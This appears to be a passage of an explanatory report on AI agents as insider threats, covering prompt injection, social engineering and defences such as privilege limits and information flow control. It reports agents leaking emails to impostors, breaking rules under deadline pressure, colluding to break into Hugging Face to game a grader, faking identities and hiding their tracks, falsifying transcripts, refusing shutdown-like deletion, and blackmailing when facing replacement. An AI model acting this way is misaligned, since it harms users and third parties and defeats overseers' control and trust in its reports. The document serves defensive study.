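Developers can respond by training and testing models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI does this in training with GPT-Red, and Anthropic does it in testing. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models in such tests, although it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. These methods address the weak testing criticized in the study, but they don't give models the separation between instructions and data that David C says they lack.

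### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Some designs assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they try to limit what it can do next. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to delete files, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to delete files either.

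This applies least privilege moment by moment, and it resembles Hardy's solution for the compiler. The permission comes from whoever is making the request, and the software around the model enforces the limit whether or not the model notices the attack.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, works out the steps of a task from the user's request before outside text can influence them. Text from an email can then fill in a detail, such as a date, but can't add a step. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach called information flow control, which tracks where each piece of information came from and can block an action that depends on an untrusted source. PYMNTS says this approach is meant to prevent indirect injection deterministically, by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

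If the email agent followed a fixed plan to read the recent messages and summarise the urgent ones, the plan would have no step for marking anything as read, so the attacker's instruction would fail even if the model treated it as genuine. But if one model reads all the messages together, the attacker might still distort the summary, and the user could miss the deadline. For an agent that pays invoices, a fixed plan stops a hidden instruction from adding a second payment, but a forged invoice can still supply the wrong account number, so the company also needs a rule about which accounts the agent may pay.

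These designs make agents less flexible. A company may want an agent to read customers' problem reports and do whatever is needed to fix the problems, but the company can't plan the steps before the agent has read the reports. Under the rule that Willison and Bista discussed, an agent reading reports from the public would have no more access than the public. The company could let it draft a repair and have an employee, or a separate agent that never sees the original report, decide whether to apply it. That takes longer and reduces the savings that led the company to use an agent.

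Dziemian and colleagues also conclude from their competition that training alone isn't enough, and they call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling the agent's actions. Such designs are most justified where one mistake would be very expensive. A 0.2% chance of failure may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but at a company like C&M, an agent with access to the signing keys could lose millions by following one malicious instruction.

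## AI agents persuaded by false identities, arguments and offers

Many AI agents talk directly with customers, colleagues or strangers, so an outsider can sometimes write to them openly instead of hiding instructions in an email or web page. The outsider can lie about who they are, argue until the agent gives in, or offer something in return. Researchers and journalists have shown that lies and arguments work on some agents, but there is very little evidence on whether offers do.

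### The Agents of Chaos test

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six AI agents that had real email accounts, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. It also talked to other people, whom the paper calls non-owners, by email and on the chat service Discord. Four agents used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

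Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. They wanted to find weaknesses, so the study doesn't measure how often each attack works. The website *Agents of Chaos*, which has the same title as the paper, adds that the agents had a mandate to help any researcher who asked, so some obedience to strangers was part of their job (Shapira, 2026).

The agents carried out most of the non-owners' requests, such as running commands and transferring files, and refused mainly when a request looked openly suspicious. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he was running out of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine emails between other people.

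Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis handed it over with the number still in it.

### Posing as the owner

Ash refused one researcher's requests for information about other people and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was still the same and refused.

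The researcher then opened a new private chat under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted its memory and settings files and reassigned administrative access. Similarly, a caller turned away by one help-desk worker can phone again and reach a colleague who doesn't know about the first call.

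Another researcher later used this method to pose as Chris and report an emergency, accusing an invented man of planning to harm him. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list, and several recipients wrote to the researcher within minutes.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can compare it with the sender's ID in every chat. This would work on Discord, but if the agent also takes requests by email or on other services, those may not provide an equally reliable ID.

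Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5. The Claude agents also ran commands for strangers, but the worst leaks and the successful impersonations involved Kimi agents. This is only weak evidence that Claude is safer, because the researchers didn't try the same attacks on every agent.

### What the agents refused

Persuasion did not always work. Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in the stored emails, even after a researcher argued that it must have access to the server for that purpose. An agent also refused to send an email with a forged sender address, although the researcher flattered its abilities and insisted that the exercise would hurt nobody.

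One researcher claimed "red team" privileges, meaning permission to attack a system to test it, and asked an agent to publish a fake system update. The update contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside email address. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post the update. It also rejected more than 14 attempts to unlock forbidden answers with fake administrator commands.

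Attackers have used the same pretext outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers posed as security testers to get help from its Claude model. The case is a weaker parallel to a co-opted insider because Claude was the attackers' own tool. The victims had not given it access, so the attackers still had to break in.

A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by messaging Andy's Discord account to confirm that it still belonged to him, which would have proved nothing if the story had been true. They also rejected every proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have convinced them, much like a phone customer who has lost both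 phone and PIN.

A researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying. An employee who reports a bribe offer protects colleagues in the same way. Agents can protect each other like this only if they share information, and in the private chat Ash didn't have access even to its own earlier refusal.

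### Talking a shop into discounts

Persuasion can also work without a false identity. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) and an earlier report cover two phases of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems.

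In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to argue their own prices down. It also gave items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, though Anthropic published no count of the discounts and giveaways. Anthropic thinks that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

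For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave Claudius better tools, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved nearly nine out of ten of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers and rejected more than a hundred.

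Anthropic says the shop may have started making money despite Seymour. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses, so pairing them was a poor form of two-person approval. Making Claudius follow a procedure, such as researching prices and delivery times before answering a customer, helped more. The shop may also have improved partly because customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

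During a vote to name the new chief executive agent, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion, and Claudius believed it. The employee then proposed naming the agent after that colleague, Mihir. Claudius instead announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

### Forged papers at two newsrooms

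Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test Claudius for three weeks in late 2025. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent, trying to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent ended up offering everything for free, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*.

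When Seymour tried to restore order, a reporter produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring joy to the newspaper's staff. She added fake minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's power to approve deals. Seymour discussed this with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again. The reporters had hours to spend, and Stern, who covered the test for the newspaper, recalls colleagues working together to outsmart the agent.

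A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, did better. In 2026, while it was buying supplies for a conference, about 25 editors and reporters at the magazine *Fortune* tried to break it. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor then forged a letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior staff and claiming that the request was officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

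This may show progress against forged documents, but it is only one attempt. The refusals to buy forbidden goods are weaker evidence of progress, because even the first version of Claudius refused orders for sensitive items while giving discounts to almost anyone who pushed. Lichtenberg doesn't describe anyone haggling with Vendo over prices.

### Guilt, and rules that change later

In the *Agents of Chaos* test, Ash named six researchers in a public post without asking them. When one complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher said this was not enough and kept asking for more. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server. When other people wrote to it after that, it kept replying that it would not answer them.

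This is the study's closest case to blackmail, because the researcher used a real mistake as leverage. But Ash refused to delete its whole memory file, and it immediately agreed to stay when its owner said the server was Ash's own. If the owner had been away, they would have learned of this only later.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory. The researcher later added invented holidays with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server after the researcher added a list of banned members.

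The researcher had to persuade Ash only once and could then change its behaviour by planting instructions in the page, much as Fahd's malware gave him lasting access at AT&T.

### Deadlines as an excuse to break a rule

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested pressure more systematically. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing agent and choose one of five printer toner suppliers. A state environmental rule covered purchases over $1,000. The two suppliers with the relevant environmental certificate charged $5,200 or more, while the cheapest one without it charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

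The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine for breaking it and what the requesting employee said, and ran each combination 25 times. The table shows how often eight of the models chose a certified supplier when the prompt mentioned the rule without making it a command and described a small, unlikely fine. The figures without pressure come from a separate set of runs.

| Model | No pressure | Urgent deadline | Urgent deadline, with an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asks |
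|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 84% or more | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% or more | 9% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 0% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 0% | 12% |

Okamoto and colleagues call urgency a weakness that every model shares, since a deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all 12. That is persuasive for the models at the top of the table, but Gemini and Grok already broke the rule about nine times out of ten without a deadline, so their results are weak evidence of an effect from urgency.

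Claiming authority worked less well. When an employee said they knew the rule and were overruling it, GPT-OSS still gave them a certified supplier in 67% of runs. Qwen did so in only 12%, so the models could not be relied on to follow the rule.

The test left out the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also only indirect evidence about outsiders, because the pressure came from employees the agent was supposed to serve. But an outsider posing as an employee could also invent a deadline, as researchers did with Ash and Jarvis. Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to a human reviewer. That would delay genuinely urgent requests, as a 24-hour wait for a new SIM card would.

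In 96% of the study's 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the rule in its explanation but still recommended an uncertified supplier. A company could catch most such cases by reading these explanations, whereas a bribed employee has good reason not to leave a written account.

### Whether an agent can be bribed

A bribe tempts a human insider because they get to keep it. An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so it is unclear what the promised sum in the bribery model would be worth to it. None of these tests included an offer, from a person or another agent, of money, computing power or anything else for the agent's own use in return for breaking a rule.

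A few episodes come close. The researcher who made Ash feel responsible for the privacy breach, or at least act as if it did, offered to forgive it if it deleted its whole memory file. Ash declined, saying it would not give up existing "as a coherent agent", though it had already made several smaller concessions without being promised forgiveness. In the first phase of Project Vend, someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. This was an honest offer to the shop, not a bribe. Claudius passed up the $85 profit, saying only that it would keep the request in mind, even though it gave stock away to people who offered nothing.

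Research on persuading chatbots has looked at reciprocity, the sense that one owes something in return for a favour. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists appeals to past cooperation among the ways to get unsafe answers from a model, and *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) builds harmful requests around reciprocity and six other principles of persuasion. However, reminding a chatbot of past favours is not the same as paying it, and a chatbot can write something harmful without misusing access to a company's systems.

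An offer that benefits the agent's principal may be more effective. In the purchasing test, breaking the rule saved the company at least $2,400 if the agent chose the cheapest supplier, and the agent gained nothing. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed in only 34% of runs. When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it obeyed in every run again. It behaved as if the small fine were a price worth paying to break the rule. Five of the 12 models obeyed the command every time, even when the prompt mentioned the small fine.

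A supplier could exploit this without secretly paying anyone. A dishonest human buyer would probably want a kickback for choosing an uncertified supplier, since they could lose their job. An agent might choose that supplier simply because it is cheaper, and the company would take on the legal risk along with the discount. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. They then dropped the plan, which suggests they had overlooked the law rather than decided to break it.

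A proper test of bribery would make the same forbidden request with and without an offer, then compare how often the agent complied. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether an agent that accepted an offer would have complied anyway. An outsider has no reason to pay if the agent will comply for free, as Ash did when it gave 124 email records to a man who said he was short of time.

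## Where the comparison between people and AI agents holds and fails

When a developer sells his login for cash or an AI agent hands a stranger private emails, the outsider is after the insider's access, so some of the same defences work in both cases.

### What carries over

Recruiters often want access more than talent. The C&M developer was junior, and the Tesla employee didn't have a technical job. Wendi Whitmore, head of security intelligence at Palo Alto Networks, says attackers now use companies' AI systems for their access too. In an interview with The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reproduces, she says intruders used to move through a network looking for administrator passwords, but now go straight to the company's internal language model and have it do the work. She gives no figures, and her company sells protection against such attacks.

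An agent can also have skills that a bribed employee lacks. The C&M thieves had to tell the developer which commands to enter, but an agent that writes code and knows the company's systems may need to be told only the goal.

The harmful action looks authorised whether the co-opted insider is a person or an AI agent. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Ryan McCurdy of the software company Liquibase says that an agent under an attacker's control may still be acting within its permissions. He wants companies to apply the same controls whether or not an agent is compromised, because the risk comes from the change it makes.

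OpenAI makes a similar argument by comparing agents to customer support staff, according to Blockchain News. A support worker can issue refunds, but fixed rules in the software cap the amount and flag suspicious patterns. The cap limits the damage whether the worker is greedy, careless or deceived, while the threat of prison mainly deters malicious workers. This difference matters because most human insider incidents are not malicious. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a Ponemon report that attributes 53% of incidents to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users, and 27% to malice.

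A company that runs many agents also needs a cap on the total they can pay out. If a thousand agents can each refund $80, a message that works on all of them could cost the company $80,000.

### No salary to lose and no bribe to collect

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that AI models don't betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the usual motives of human spies. Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore compares agents to interns with "no fear of HR". Higher pay and longer prison sentences can't deter an agent, so penalties have to fall on the company that built or deployed it, much as Clorox is trying to make Cognizant pay for its help desk's actions.

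Agents may still respond to promises and threats. In the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, about 6,600 attempts offered the agent rewards such as points or praise, or threatened it with bad reviews or shutdown. These succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The difference is weak evidence that promises and threats helped, because attempts combined about four tactics on average and skilled participants may have favoured this tactic.

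If promises do work on agents, they are much cheaper than bribes. Kriuchkov spent days negotiating over escrow and an advance because the Tesla employee wanted proof that the group would pay, but nobody in the competition had to deliver the points they promised to agents.

### Why copies make poor colleagues

A recruiter who bribes phone salespeople has to persuade each one separately. But AI agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so a message that fools one has a good chance of fooling the others. When attacks from the 2026 competition were rerun, at least half of those on Claude and GPT models worked again. If a thousand similar agents read the same web page and half of them obey a hidden instruction, the outsider controls 500 agents by writing one message.

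Agents can also spread a manipulation themselves. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash, the agent that accepted a "constitution" which a researcher could secretly edit, shared the document with other agents without being told to.

Shared weaknesses also undermine two-person approval. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of fooling an agent, and half the messages that fool it also fool a second copy. Both will approve the harmful action 5% of the time, compared with 1% if they decided independently.

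A different model can be a much better second approver, but the choice of model matters. In the competition's reruns, only 1% to 5% of the attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models. Opus 4.5 would therefore have been a useful check on an agent running on GPT-5, but the reverse arrangement would have worked poorly. Newer models may behave differently. Showing the second model only the proposed action should also help, because the outsider's message then can't reach it directly.

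### How repeated attempts add up

An outsider who fails to fool an agent can usually try again at little cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)^k

The table shows what this means for several success rates. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

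| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If developers cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the outsider needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That would be a serious obstacle for a recruiter who has to fly to Nevada each time, but not for someone sending automated emails. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low success rate can pose a real risk.

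However, attempts aren't fully independent. In the competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, as the formula would predict, but the successes were spread unevenly across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario, and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. They should have succeeded in about 30 if each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario and the attempts had been spread evenly.

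Participants may have neglected some scenarios, but the model was probably also much harder to fool in some than in others. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest this. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt to fool it succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts. The actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. A company therefore needs to test its agent on the particular job it does, because an average across many jobs could greatly understate or overstate the risk.

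### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents can also do serious harm without an outsider manipulating them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can break into a program using one specified flaw.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could redact confidential information from their report.

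ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents assigned these programs began looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of them hoped to find information about the program that would score their work. They thought it would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They were wrong, and could have got a perfect score with a shortcut they had already found.

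OpenAI set the task, but the agents themselves chose to attack Hugging Face, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider chooses the harmful goal. Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One decided not to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in.

Some of the agents recruited others. The main coordinating agent told several agents to find others that had little computing budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. When one hesitated, another urged it to honour its commitment. A human recruiter might also look for people with little to lose, but these agents all worked for the same company, and no outsider gained from what they did. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have taken messages from one another as instructions, and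 an OpenAI researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

### Telling manipulation from an agent's own failure

If an outsider has manipulated an agent, the log should contain the outsider's text before the harmful action. Investigators can remove that text and rerun the task several times. If the agent then behaves normally, the text was probably the cause. At Hugging Face there was no outsider's message to remove, but investigators could instead change the task or stop the agents from communicating.

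Experiments in 2025 used a similar comparison to study models that acted against their principal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the models took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals, but behaved ethically when researchers removed those conditions. Telling them not to blackmail anyone reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

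The right remedy depends on the cause. Keeping outside text away from an agent's decisions protects against manipulation, but it wouldn't have stopped the first agents at OpenAI from looking for ways to cheat. Blocking those agents' messages would probably have kept the attack smaller, but to address the cause, OpenAI would have to look at the impossible tasks and what its training had rewarded.

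According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether bad behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root cause. METR's investigation with Redwood did not cover those questions, so although it describes in detail what the agents did, it can't show whether OpenAI's fixes will work.

Agents that go wrong on their own may be more common than manipulated ones. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, cites a Google DeepMind review of a million records of agents at work, in which most incidents came from overeagerness, not malice. If that is right, a company that defends only against outsiders will miss most of its incidents. Limiting what agents can access reduces the damage whether an agent was manipulated or went wrong on its own.

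### When the AI is the outsider

That same month, an AI agent tried to manipulate a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks, and some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It needed approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts.

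The agent researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

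The maintainer was the insider, with the authority to accept or reject code. The agent was the outsider, as Kriuchkov was at Tesla, but it used false identities instead of money. Nobody at AISI had told it to deceive anyone. It began misbehaving on its own while trying to complete its assigned task, before it tried to manipulate the maintainer. The agent also tried to get other people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, which shows that an agent nobody has manipulated can become a source of prompt injections for others.

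AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and an error in some prompts made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. But some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

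AISI says several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them. After the report, security specialists warned against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). A second approver would help, but the project would have to know that this person was real, because an agent that can invent several supporters could also invent a reviewer.

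### Testing, logs and shutting agents down

A company can test an agent far more thoroughly than an employee. Dziemian and colleagues could rerun thousands of attacks on up to 15 models, but an employer can't reasonably offer a job applicant thousands of bribes. Testers can also return an agent to its original state, change one sentence and try again, which they can't do with an employee who remembers the last fake phishing email. Because copies of an agent share weaknesses, a fix to the model can protect all of them at once.

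But testers find problems only in the situations they create. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Agents also leave much better records than people do. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Investigators of a bribed employee would usually find at most a few messages and a record of a payment.

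The agents had inserted false entries about what an agent had done into at least 96 of these transcripts, or about 7%. The entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler changes. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

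Companies can cut off both agents and people quickly once they notice a problem. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, and the BBC promptly cut off Joe Tidy's access. But a company can stop all copies of an agent at once, without holding a disciplinary hearing or finding replacements.

An organisation first has to notice the problem and know which agents it has. The unsanctioned behaviour at AISI began on 25 July, three days before the alert. An opinion article in SC Media says that almost no company keeps a list of its agents as it does for its staff, and that agents work so fast that acting after the fact is too late.

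Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind. One of AISI's agents posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

### Whether agents report an approach

The Tesla plot failed because an employee told his manager about it. An AI agent that reported suspicious messages as reliably would make repeated attempts much riskier for the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of causing an alarm, the attacker has at most a one in eleven chance of succeeding before the first alarm, however many attempts they plan.

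There is little evidence that AI agents warn each other about people trying to co-opt them. In the *Agents of Chaos* test, an agent named Doug warned another agent, Mira, about a researcher who was trying the same approach on both of them, but this was a single exchange.

The 2026 competition offers indirect evidence, because an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user as well as cause harm. When the models took the harmful action, the final message met the requirements for concealment in only about 24% of cases for Opus 4.5 and about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the remaining cases the user might have noticed something, but the harm had already happened, and the message may have contained only a passing clue, which is closer to a failed attempt at concealment than to a report.

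The evidence from Hugging Face is more discouraging. In their roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to contact anyone and didn't look for one.

Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead. One asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another objected that this would be social engineering. The first agent dropped the plan, but the agent that objected had supplied logins for the attack.

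The case is good evidence that agents don't reliably look for help on their own, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a stranger's bribe or trick, because these agents were not hiding an outsider's approach. They also had no user to talk to and no clear instructions for reporting problems, so an agent with an easy way to contact a security team might do much better.

An AI agent that is willing to report manipulation won't do so if it mistakes an outsider's text for a genuine instruction, just as a help-desk worker won't report a caller they believe. The text can also include an instruction to keep quiet, and a message that fools one copy of the agent may well fool another copy that checks for suspicious messages.

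False alarms are another problem. If an agent reads 10,000 messages a day, ten of them malicious, and flags 80% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest, the security team will get eight real warnings and about 100 false ones. The team may then start to ignore the warnings. Companies can and should measure both rates before they rely on an agent's warnings. Alarms from software outside the model would still work when the agent has been fooled.

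### Whether "insider" is the right word

Security specialists disagree about whether to call AI agents insiders. Whitmore says the agent itself is becoming "the new insider threat", and TechTarget calls agentic AI an insider risk. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) applies the term to the Hugging Face break-in, where no outsider manipulated the agents. Lawfare says more cautiously that a model with tasks, access and discretion is in an "insider-like position".

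Calling an AI agent an insider makes sense if the word means anyone with legitimate access, as in the British government's current definition. It is also a reminder for companies to keep a list of their agents, monitor what they do and give them only the permissions they need. Whitmore recommends this last practice, known as least privilege, "just like we would do for humans".

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that phrases like "going rogue" suit AI companies because they make the models sound independent and draw attention away from human decisions. The July incidents support this argument. AISI chose to allow internet access, and OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and didn't isolate them properly.

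Others blame how the systems work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing agents in healthcare, calls prompt injection a structural feature rather than a fixable bug. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Dell's security chief, John Scimone, says in The Indian Express' *AI agents are not inherently malicious but can be relentless* that agents can cause harm by persistently pursuing their goals when companies don't govern them properly.

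OpenAI uses the human comparison to guide its designs, and says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The Decoder calls an earlier comparison between prompt injection and online scams misleading. The comparison is useful if it leads a company to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage, but misleading if the company concludes that an agent, like its staff, mainly needs better training.

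The label matters most for how companies respond to the risk. The SC Media article, which applies the insider-risk approach to agents, recommends learning how each agent normally behaves and catching any deviation, a defence it says attackers can't defeat through persuasion. But such monitoring could easily miss harmful actions that resemble an agent's ordinary work, as those in the 2026 competition did. A company that treats the risk as a design problem would instead limit what an agent can do after reading a stranger's text, which protects the company even when a harmful action looks normal.
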